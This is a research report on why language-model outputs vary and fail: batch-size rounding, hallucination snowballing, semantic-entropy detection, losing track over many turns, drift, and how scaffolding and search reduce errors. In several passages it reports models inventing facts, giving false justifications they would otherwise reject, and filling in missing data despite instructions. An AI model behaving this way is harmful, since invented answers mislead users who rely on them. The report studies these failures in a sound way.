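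Rounding would not make results vary if the numbers in a sum were always added in the same order. Horace He rejects, for language models, the common explanation that the order varies because a graphics chip works on many parts of a sum at once and adds them as they finish. The operations these models use at inference avoid depending on which part finishes first. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on one chip gave exactly the same result every time.

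The size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, changes between runs. When the batch is large, each of the chip's cores can add up a whole sum alone. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and then combine their subtotals. Grouping the same numbers differently changes the rounding, so a user's result depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

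These differences change the chosen token only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an example. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured these shifts in four models with 8 to 12 billion weights. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The shifts were similar in size across all four models. Fu and colleagues infer that models differ in stability mainly because some more often assign intermediate probabilities to possible next tokens, or write longer answers. The shifts also slightly change the odds of each draw when tokens are sampled.

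Horace He asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference was not a hallucination.

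### How much does rounding affect accuracy?

Yuan and colleagues ran four models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, in 12 set-ups that combined two types of graphics chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. They used greedy decoding throughout and repeated the tests in three number formats. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. FP16, also 16-bit, keeps slightly more, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven.

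The results varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. The table gives standard deviations across the 12 set-ups:

| Format | Accuracy on AIME'24 | Accuracy on MATH500 | Length of AIME'24 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 points | 1.04 points | 9,190 tokens |
| FP16 | 5.74 points | 1.12 points | 5,990 tokens |
| FP32 | 0 | 0.12 points | 0 |

AIME'24 is a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points, and a deviation of 9 points corresponds to about three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, more than 90% of the model's responses diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32, but accuracy barely changed. This means the model usually wrote a different solution without becoming more or less likely to be right.

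The two models without reasoning training varied much less on AIME'24, by under 2 points in BF16. Reasoning models write far longer responses, which gives a small difference more time to grow, and their two most likely tokens often have nearly equal probabilities.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition partly to the timing of parallel threads, and He quotes their account as an example of the explanation he rejects. Yuan's measurements don't depend on which explanation is right, because the team changed the batch size and hardware directly. Roig's results suggest that the effect on average accuracy is also small in larger models. When seven models ran at temperature zero, each model's overall accuracy differed by less than one point between NVIDIA and AMD chips.

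### What exact reproducibility costs

Horace He's remedy is to rewrite the basic operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This made all 1,000 texts about Feynman identical, but it also slowed the software. Generating 1,000 short responses with a model with 8 billion weights took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one.

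On a shared server, making one user's answers reproducible can slow the service for users who don't need reproducibility. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when a single request requires exact reproducibility and forces its whole batch to use the slower operations, the server's output falls by 56%. LLM-42 instead generates text at full speed, checks only the requests that need to be reproducible, and regenerates any tokens that fail the check. *CoRun* (2026) found that this works well when few requests need checking, but that when all of them did, LLM-42 was slower than the method it was meant to improve on.

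Higher precision is another option. According to Yuan and colleagues, FP32 doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. They propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps the share of responses that diverge below 3.4%.

Fixing the arithmetic may still not make the answers repeatable. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the output can also depend on how the software around the model splits a long prompt and which earlier results it reuses. Agents add further sources of variation. Hydari and Iqbal note that fixing the seed does not prevent a web page from changing or a database from timing out.

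Exact reproducibility is useful for debugging and comparing models, and it can also matter for training, because rounding during inference can affect the weights a model learns. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates the answers and another calculates how to change the weights. If the two round differently, the model learns from answers that a slightly different model generated. In one of He's experiments, the reward collapsed partway through training for this reason. Training went smoothly when the two programs matched exactly, and also when He applied a standard statistical correction for the mismatch.

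### Does determinism hide something useful?

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that determinism should not be the goal. A language model computes a distribution over possible answers, and in their view showing only one answer hides the others. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to a prompt 1% of the time when sampled at a temperature of 1. A tester who uses greedy decoding will never see that reply, but if 1,000 users send the prompt to a chatbot that samples at that temperature, about ten will. Joshi and colleagues also point to methods that need varied answers, such as sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer.

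They separate three standards that people tend to run together:

- **Bitwise determinism** requires exactly the same text every time.
- **Distributional reproducibility** allows the text to vary, but each kind of answer must turn up equally often whatever the hardware or server load.
- **Semantic stability** requires only that the meaning or the outcome stay the same.

The texts about Feynman failed the first standard at the 103rd token, but a reader looking for his birthplace would hardly have noticed.

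This is a good argument against testing a model with one greedy answer per question, but a weaker one against He's fix, which removes variation caused by server load without changing the model's probabilities. With the fix, a tester could still sample 1,000 different answers using 1,000 seeds and reproduce any of them. Variation from server load isn't a good substitute for seeded sampling, because it reflects how busy the server was more than what the model might have answered.

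### How one error leads to others

Each token a model outputs becomes part of its context, and the model has no separate record of which parts of the text are well supported and which came from an unlucky draw. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of an agent handling a refund dispute, which looks up the order first in one run and passes the case to a person in another. The two actions return different information, so from then on the agent is working on a different problem in each run.

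Zhang, Press and colleagues showed in 2023, in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, that an early error can lead a model to state things it would otherwise reject. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that the models tended to answer with an immediate yes or no, although the right answer took several steps to work out. When asked whether 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 answered no and gave 13 × 745 = 9,677 as the reason. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9,685. Asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 correctly answered no. ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false explanations as wrong when they were presented separately, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

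The models therefore gave false explanations because they had already written "no", which a factorization usually follows, and not out of ignorance. Telling them to reason step by step before answering prevented many of the errors. However, Zhang and colleagues chose questions on which the first word was likely to be wrong, so their results don't show how common such errors are in ordinary use.

Current reasoning models reason before they answer, so they avoid committing to an answer early, but they can still make errors in their reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning containing false facts more often ends in a wrong answer. This is consistent with snowballing, but it could also mean that hard questions cause both.

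Sinha, Arun and colleagues ran a cleaner test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) by deliberately inserting errors. They had models keep a running total over many turns. When they wrote mistakes into the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes in later ones. Larger models did not solve the problem, but models trained to think before answering largely avoided it. The errors in the context triggered the failure at inference, and a change in training made models resistant to it.

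### Disagreement as a warning sign

If a model has no idea when someone was born, it spreads its probability over many dates, and repeated draws will disagree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues turned this into a test for invented answers in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They sample several answers to a question and use a language model to group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. The semantic entropy is

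SE = −(sum of P(C) × ln P(C) over all groups C)

where P(C) is the probability of group *C*, which a tester can estimate from its share of the answers. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split seven to three, it is 0.61. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai were all different, so their entropy is ln 3, or about 1.1. Grouping by meaning matters because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different texts but the same answer.

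Researchers score such detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignores meaning. *Decoding Memories* (2025) reports that SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that also compares sampled answers, scored between 0.60 and 0.75 on two older models. Disagreement between answers is useful for detecting false ones, but it is far from reliable.

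Some of the mistakes are false alarms. "Queens, New York" implies "New York City" but not the reverse, so a strict grouping would count these two true answers as a disagreement. Sampling at a higher temperature produces more disagreement, but *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tried temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 and found no consistent improvement in detection, because the extra variety often had nothing to do with hallucination. With greedy decoding, repeated answers nearly always agree, so a developer who sets the temperature to zero to keep a product consistent can no longer use disagreement as a warning, unless the software samples extra answers in the background.

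The method also misses any error that the model repeats. Farquhar and colleagues say they designed it to detect arbitrary inventions, not falsehoods a model has learned. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, all ten sampled answers may be Sydney, and the entropy will then be zero.

This limitation becomes more serious as models improve. Tan and colleagues found that larger models make far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones. Suppose a small model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and its samples disagree on 12 of those. A perfect detector of disagreement would catch 60% of the errors. If a larger model makes only two inconsistent errors but the same eight consistent ones, the detector would catch 20%. To find the other eight, someone has to compare the answers with a source outside the model.

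## Why do models lose track in long conversations?

Models often lose track because they answer before they have all the relevant information, then build on that answer when more arrives. This can happen as early as the second message. Very long contexts cause additional problems. Researchers disagree about to what extent the remedy is better training or better management of the context. Figueiredo and Franceschi favor managing the context.

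### One instruction spread over several messages

The main evidence comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which took about 600 complete instructions and split each into short pieces. In one math problem, Jay needs 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the numbers one at a time in later messages. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours instead of the correct five.

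GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. The tested model was not told that more information was coming. Software graded each full answer it gave, and the conversation ended when an answer was right or the pieces ran out. The model got credit for its best answer, so it had several chances, whereas a model given the whole instruction had only one.

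Laban and colleagues ran 15 models on six tasks: writing Python functions, database queries and calls to software tools, solving elementary math problems, describing tables, and summarizing documents. They ran each instruction ten times in each format at a temperature of 1, producing over 200,000 conversations.

Splitting an instruction might lose information or make the wording harder to follow. To check this, the researchers also put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. The models scored about 95% as well as they did with the original instruction, but only 61% as well on average when the pieces arrived one at a time.

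The 2025 version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* also gives the fall as 35%, in the caption to its first figure. The 39% is the better number because it matches the average of the 15 models' results, and the 2026 conference version changes the caption to 39%. The fall is relative, so a model that started at 90% would drop to about 55%.

Strong models lost about as much of their performance as weak ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5% and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5%. Reasoning didn't help either, since o3 kept 64.1% and DeepSeek-R1 kept 60.8%.

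The effect disappeared in a seventh task, translating a German document that arrived two sentences at a time. New sentences don't change the translation of earlier ones, so the model can simply add to its previous work. Several turns alone therefore don't cause the problem. Laban and colleagues think it arises when each new piece of information changes the whole answer.

### Lost ability or inconsistency?

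Laban and colleagues divide the fall in performance into two parts, using the ten scores for each instruction. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of those scores, which shows how well a model does in its best runs. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instructions reduced aptitude by 16% on average and increased unreliability by 112%. They conclude that the models became much less reliable but only slightly less able.

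These measures exaggerate the contrast. In four of the six tasks, each run scores either 0 or 100. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the full instruction, but in only six when it gets the pieces separately. Its average falls by 40%, yet its aptitude is still 100, and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. Aptitude hardly falls until the model fails in nearly every run. The results show that models can still solve most of the problems in some runs, but they don't show that random sampling causes the failures.

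Lowering the temperature tests that more directly. The table shows unreliability in points, so lower is better:

| Format | GPT-4o-mini, temperature 1 | GPT-4o-mini, temperature 0 | GPT-4o, temperature 1 | GPT-4o, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 16.0 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 2.8 |
| All pieces in one message | 20.2 | 9.5 | 20.2 | 5.8 |
| One piece per message, simulated user at temperature 1 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 31.8 |
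| One piece per message, simulated user at temperature 0 | 38.5 | 30.5 | 35.8 | 29.7 |

Setting the temperature to zero made answers much more consistent when the whole task came in one message, but it helped far less when the task was split across several. Even with both the model and the simulated user at zero, unreliability stayed around 30 points. Laban and colleagues explain that a one-token difference in an early turn can change everything after it, much as with the snowballing errors described in the previous section.

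### Repeating the earlier information

They also tried two ways of reminding the models what the user had said. In one, every message repeated all the earlier pieces. In the other, the conversation ran as usual and then a final message restated everything. These are average scores on four tasks:

| Format | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
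| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a final recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating the pieces in every message recovered 31% of the lost points for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. A recap in the final message recovered about half, but in a real product there is no way to know which message will be last. Warning the model that the user might leave out details added only about 1%.

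GPT-4o scored 76.6 with the recap and 90.9 with the single message, although both contain the same information. The main difference is the conversation before the recap, so something in the earlier turns seems to harm the answer even when the latest message contains every fact. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation.

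### Do models from 2026 still get lost?

Newer models still lose track, though somewhat less. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward in early 2026 and found that accuracy fell by an average of 33%, compared with 39% before. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) ran the same six tasks at temperature zero. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. Grok scored highest with full instructions, but Luna lost the fewest points, so a model that does well with full instructions won't necessarily do well in a conversation.

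Models also struggle when users change their minds. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 lost roughly 30% of its accuracy on database questions when the user's aims changed partway through. On software repairs, GPT-5.1 often used all 100 of its allowed tool calls without finishing.

Not every test shows a large decline. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether personal assistants keep using the right evidence from past interactions as the conversation's state changes. GPT-5 did so in all three states for 76 of 100 cases, while Claude Haiku 4.5 declined more clearly. How much performance declines therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

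### Does drift keep growing?

If every turn added a little error, a model would move further from its instructions for as long as the conversation lasted. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift instead settles at a stable level. They compare the tested model's token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, which receives the original goal and the same conversation. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

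D_t = sum of q_t(y) × ln(q_t(y) ÷ p_t(y)) over all possible outputs y

Here *q_t* is the tested model's distribution at turn *t*, and *p_t* is GPT-4.1's. If the two are identical, the divergence is zero. If the tested model gives two outputs a 50% chance each, and GPT-4.1 gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51. The divergence measures how much the tested model differs from GPT-4.1, which may itself be wrong.

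Dongre and colleagues describe how the divergence changes from one turn to the next with the equation

D_(t+1) = D_t + g_t(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

The term *g_t* is the systematic change, η is random noise of limited size, and δ is the effect of any reminder. The divergence *D_t* settles if *g_t* is positive when the divergence is low and negative when it is high. To test for this, the researchers fit the average change to a straight line, a + b × *D_t*. The equilibrium is −a/b, where the expected change is zero. For example, if *a* is 6 and *b* is −0.5, a divergence that starts at 0 would rise to 6, then 9, then 10.5, and approach 12.

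In the first of two test settings, models repeatedly rewrote a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, within a word limit. Over eight turns, the user made requests that conflicted with these rules, such as adding a personal anecdote. The second setting used τ-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations with shops and airlines. The tested models played customers with fixed goals, such as exchanging a keyboard, so this setting measured drift in simulated users rather than in assistants.

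In both settings, the divergence fluctuated without growing steadily. In τ-bench, Dongre and colleagues also restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7, with these average results:

| Model | Divergence without reminders | Divergence with reminders | Judge's score without reminders | Judge's score with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
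| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Another language model, OpenAI's o1, used a five-point scale to rate how well each reply fitted the customer's profile and goal. The reminders improved these ratings and reduced divergence by 6% to 12%. A second table in the paper shows reductions of 16% to 42% on a different scale, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In some cases, divergence rose again after the reminder.

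These results are evidence against rapid, unlimited growth in divergence, but weaker evidence for a force that pulls models back. Three of the six slopes (*b*) that Dongre and colleagues report are close to −1, and independent random numbers scattered around a fixed average would give the same slope. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, the slope is −2.4. In their equation, any slope below −2 makes the divergence swing more widely each turn. Eight turns are also too few to rule out slow growth.

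Other studies give mixed results. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which tests models on real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 after the first turn. GPT-4o and Gemini also dropped sharply and then leveled off, but Llama got worse at every turn. Only 40 of the 238 conversations reached the last turn, so the later scores come from a smaller and possibly different set of conversations.

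Laban and colleagues found a similar pattern when they divided the same 31 instructions into one to eight pieces. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability rose from 32 points with one piece to 65 with three, then stayed between 53 and 59 with more pieces. GPT-4o's rose from 19 points with one piece to 49 with two and 71 with eight.

*Shadows in the Attention* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that changes inside six small models leveled off after five to seven additions to the context. The hallucination rate also leveled off, but it had started at around 80% to 90% and could not rise much further. The paper's detector also counted an answer as a hallucination if it named any fact missing from the reference answers, which would include some true statements.

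When each turn builds on the last, damage can grow even if the error rate stays constant. *LLMs Lose ~25% of Document Content During Long Editing Sessions* (2026) reports that loss for the top models in a Microsoft Research test, which included GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Losing 1.4% of a document with every edit would add up to about the same loss after 20 edits, but rare, severe failures caused most of the damage in that test, so neither gradual drift nor a stable equilibrium describes it well.

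### Early assumptions that persist

The best-supported explanation for why models lose track is that they guess too early and then rely on the guess. In the Python and math tasks, Laban and colleagues compared conversations by when the model first offered a full answer. Scores averaged 30.9 when that answer came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Some of this difference may come from the problems themselves, since models might wait longer to answer certain kinds.

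Laban and colleagues think models also keep parts of earlier attempts that they should have discarded. Correct Python programs that models wrote over several turns were 27% longer on average than correct programs written from the full instruction.

Li and colleagues tested this by changing the conversation without changing the model's weights. They replaced all of a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again. About 51% of failed conversations then succeeded, but 15% of successful ones failed. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, whereas splitting the instructions had lowered the five models' scores by an average of 18.6 points.

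The small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Removing the replies raised scores by 22.3 points on calls to software tools but lowered them by 13.3 points on Python tasks, perhaps because earlier replies contained useful code. Repeating "Acknowledged" until it matched the length of the original replies had almost the same effect as using it once, so the benefit did not come from shortening the text.

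Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the instruction had lowered the score. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements must have been luck, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation, and rerunning a replacement did not always give the same result. But in a smaller test with Qwen3-14B, replacing a reply raised the score by 8.5 points more than rerunning the conversation did.

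The harm in these cases comes through the context, but the habit of guessing early may come from training. Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) that training for helpfulness favors giving a provisional answer over repeatedly asking for information. Laban and colleagues cite research in which people were 15 times more likely than models to ask follow-up questions. The habit isn't universal, though. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which gave models a search system, 44.2% of replies attempted an answer and 40.7% asked for clarification.

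Training only on single messages could cause the guessing, but so could multi-turn training that rewards immediate answers. The evidence here therefore doesn't show that a shortage of multi-turn training examples is the cause.

### Weakening attention to the first instructions

A transformer assigns attention weights to the tokens in its context, and these weights add up to 1. As the conversation grows, the opening instructions share that total with more text, so their influence could weaken. Reminders help, which fits this explanation, and they work without further training, which suggests the problem lies in context management. But a reminder also repeats the instruction in the newest message, where it may have more influence even if the original instruction's influence hasn't weakened.

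Laban and colleagues' summarization task suggests that models neglect the middle of a conversation more than the beginning or end. Users supplied new documents at each turn, and the models cited the documents they used. The models favored the first and last documents over those in between. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to the newest documents, but only 8% went to those from the second or third turn.

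Retrieving earlier facts helped only slightly in a test by Liu and colleagues. They gave GPT-4o-mini a memory system called Mem0, which stores facts from the conversation and retrieves them later, and its average score rose from 53.6% to 56.5%. Adding a summary raised the score from the same baseline to 54.7%. Retrieval should have largely solved the problem if forgetting were the main cause. The model also still had the whole conversation in its context, so it more likely failed to combine the facts correctly than lost access to them.

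### Poor use of long contexts

Long contexts can't explain most of Laban and colleagues' results. All their conversations contained fewer than 20,000 tokens, and most had fewer than 8,000, far below what current models accept. Summarization used the most text, but Li and colleagues found that performance was most stable on that task.

Models do have trouble with much longer texts. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compares models on a demanding test of finding information in texts of up to a million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on texts of between 512,000 and a million tokens.

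All three models accept texts of that length, so these differences suggest that a model's design and training affect how well it uses a long context. They provide little evidence about whether developers need more multi-turn conversations in the training data, because a model could learn to use long documents without learning when to ask a question. Developers can also avoid part of the problem by giving the model less text.

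### Changing the context or changing the model

Liu and colleagues' remedy for getting lost is to have a second model, called a mediator, rewrite the conversation as one complete request. The assistant then answers that request instead of the original conversation. The mediator follows rules that another model wrote by comparing failed conversations with single-message versions that succeeded. One rule is to collect only the details the user provided and ignore the assistant's earlier replies.

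| Model | Full instruction | One piece per message | With the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

(The paper gives GPT-5.2's average with the full instruction as 92.7%, but its four task scores average 91.1%.)

The mediator recovered more than half of the lost points for all three models without changing the assistant's weights. It did much better than Mem0 or a summary, probably because it both combined the user's requirements and removed the assistant's old guesses.

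Liu and colleagues go further and argue that larger models and better training cannot solve the problem alone, because users leave out information that no model can recover. That may be true of real conversations, but it doesn't explain failures on this benchmark. By the last message the user has supplied every piece of information, and models given the same pieces in one message do nearly as well as they do with the original instruction.

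*SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the weights unchanged. Its software scores each earlier message for relevance, labels it "confirmed" or "uncertain", and gives the model the labeled history at the final turn. Average performance improved in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks, by up to 37.7%, and unreliability fell in seven of them.

The labels may not cause the gain. In Setti and colleagues' example, the math question is what percentage of students chose hip-hop dance. The software applies the label "uncertain" to both this question and the statement that the remaining students chose hip-hop, although the model needs both to answer. Some of the gain may come from restating everything in the final turn, as in Laban and colleagues' recap.

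Training can also help. Li and colleagues cite work that reduced the losses with curriculum reinforcement learning, in which training usually moves from easier examples to harder ones. One such method, by Ming Li, rewards models for accuracy and for abstaining. This targets early guessing, because a model can get a reward for not answering while it still lacks information.

Laban's retest also shows that newer models can lose less performance without a mediator, since the drop shrank from 39% to 33%. Developers changed much more than multi-turn training between those generations, so the comparison doesn't show how much that training contributed.

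## Does adding control structure around a fixed model remove the failures?

Adding control structure removes some failures and reduces others, but it works only where the surrounding software can detect errors. Broken instructions and faulty programs are often easy to detect, but confident false statements are much harder, so search tools and checkers reduce hallucination without eliminating it.

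### What a model lacks on its own

A model writes an answer using only its weights and its context. Unless the context includes evidence, the model can't check a sentence against anything outside itself. Nothing inspects the answer before the user reads it. The model stops when it outputs an end-of-reply token, with no separate test of whether the work is complete. A reasoning model can review its work, but it uses the same weights that produced any mistakes.

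Engineers handle comparable problems with feedback control, which needs a target, a measurement and a correction. A thermostat set to 20°C measures a room at 17°C and turns on the heating. Without the thermostat, a more powerful heater would be no better at keeping the room at 20°C. On the control view, a larger model has the same limitation if its errors aren't measured.

The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* argues that many of the largest gains in reliability come from changing the environment around a model rather than the model itself. It uses an example from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman: a shopping list doesn't enlarge anyone's memory, but it replaces the hard task of recalling what to buy with the easy one of recognizing it on a page. Similarly, an agent adding a feature to a large program might have to keep the project's conventions, its own progress and the format of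 every tool in one long prompt. A harness can leave the same model with less to get right unaided by storing the conventions in a file, tracking progress, enforcing the correct format for tool calls and checking the results.

*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) describes a feedback controller added to an unchanged GPT-5.1. The controller uses PID, a design common in industry that responds to the current error, the accumulated errors and how fast the error is changing. In one task from ARC, a set of puzzles about colored grids, the model had to simulate gravity. Its first answer failed a check, so the controller added a critique to the prompt. After a second failure, the controller switched the model from answering directly to writing code, which ran and passed the check.

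Accuracy on ARC as a whole stayed low even with the controller. In many failures, the agent misread the grid coordinates before it began to reason, and later reasoning or coding could not correct the error.

### What CogniConsole shows

Figueiredo and Franceschi tested the control view directly in April 2026. Their system, CogniConsole, uses ordinary program code to coordinate a task and prompts the model only for limited pieces of reasoning. They ran 489 probes, short tests of how controllable the system is, in an interactive environment with multi-step tasks. As they increased the structure around the same model from none to full scaffolding, its outputs varied less and fewer of them failed. They conclude that many failures, including context drift, arise from "under-specified control rather than insufficient capability".

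Keeping the model fixed is the experiment's main strength, because differences in training cannot explain why the scaffolded version did better. Testing several levels of structure also helps, because a steady improvement across them is harder to attribute to one lucky prompt.

The sample of 489 probes is large enough to detect big effects but not small ones. If the probes were split equally among three levels, each would have 163. With failure rates around 30%, two levels would have to differ by about 10 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The probes also share one environment's rules and situations, so they provide less evidence than 489 unrelated tasks would. An environment with explicit rules and steps also favors software that enforces them.

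A more serious problem is that scaffolding changes what the model reads. CogniConsole frames the task and selects the context, so the relevant rule may appear just before the model has to apply it, with distracting text removed. To separate the effect of the structure from the effect of the information, an experimenter would have to give the unscaffolded model the same facts and rules in plain form. Laban and colleagues used this kind of control when they put all the pieces of an instruction into one message.

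The lower failure rate is a more important result than the fall in variance. If software accepts only three possible actions at each step, a model's outputs will vary less than if it could write anything, even if every action it outputs is wrong.

The experiment's design does not support the words "rather than insufficient capability." Because it uses only one model, it can show that better control reduces failures, but not whether a more capable model would have avoided them without the scaffolding. Both could be true, and fixing a failure at inference does not necessarily show where it began.

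For tasks like these, though, it is hard to dispute that control matters. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built around unfamiliar interactive games, with the benchmark's standard interface. With a different harness it scored 99.9%, a gain of 37 points that few changes of model produce. But the score measures task success, and a model could improve on it while inventing facts such as birthdays just as often.

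### Staged workflows and a single instruction

*Explicit Cognitive Allocation* (Manzanilla-Granados, Navarrete-Cazales et al., 2025) compared a staged workflow with ordinary prompting under matched conditions. The workflow divides an inquiry into four stages: framing the question, finding established knowledge, listing the available methods, and combining the results. On a set of agriculture questions, the workflow settled on an answer earlier and stayed closer to the subject as the inquiry widened. Output from ordinary prompting varied more and did not list the available methods.

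These measures assess how well the model organizes an inquiry, not whether its statements are true. The workflow has a stage for listing methods, so we should expect its answers to list more of them. The workflow also often used more tokens than the plain model. Gekhman and colleagues found that even meaningless filler can improve a model's factual recall, so a stricter comparison would let the plain model generate as much text as the workflow does.

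A much smaller intervention gives clearer evidence about invented facts. Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff*, a September 2026 test by the operator of an online marketplace for AI agents, asked models to extract details from web pages. The pages came in pairs that differed by one row. One page showed the current price, for example, and the other left it out, but both showed a decoy such as "Was $493.00". An instruction told the model to return "null" for any missing value and not to guess. The operator then removed the instruction and ran the test again. These are the shares of missing fields that models filled in anyway:

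| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Solar Pro 4 | 35 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| All 16 models | 70.7% | 20.2% |

The weights and the web pages were identical in both conditions, so the instruction must account for nearly all of the drop. Permission to leave a field blank may have mattered as much as the words "Do not guess". Each model ran only once. The scores cover only the pages where the answer was missing, so they don't show whether the instruction also made models leave out values that were on the page.

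With the same instruction, models invented between 3% and 53% of the missing fields. Extra software did not reliably help either. Three commercial extraction services given that instruction invented between 23% and 67% of the missing fields, compared with an average of 20% for the plain models. The services may use weaker models, but the finished products were often no safer than a bare model.

### What search does to hallucination

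Search gives a model the outside reference it lacks, and it works very well on short factual questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with thinking and web search reaches 95.1% on SimpleQA, where about 3% of the reference answers are wrong. The paper introduces a harder test because questions like these had become too easy.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions about law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Except in programming, the tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. A judge based on GPT-5-mini then looks for the source, reads its full text where possible, and checks whether it exists and supports the claim. A failure on either count is a hallucination, so unlike elsewhere in this report, a true claim with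 the wrong citation also counts. In programming, a response counts as a hallucination if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

In a check of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human annotators on 97% of decisions about whether a source was real and 88% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively.

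Fan and colleagues published their results in February 2026 and ran two of the leading models of the time with and without web search. The hallucination rates were:

| Subject | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 with thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 with thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
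| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The rate rose in two of the eight comparisons (Opus on programming and GPT-5.2 on law), but both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

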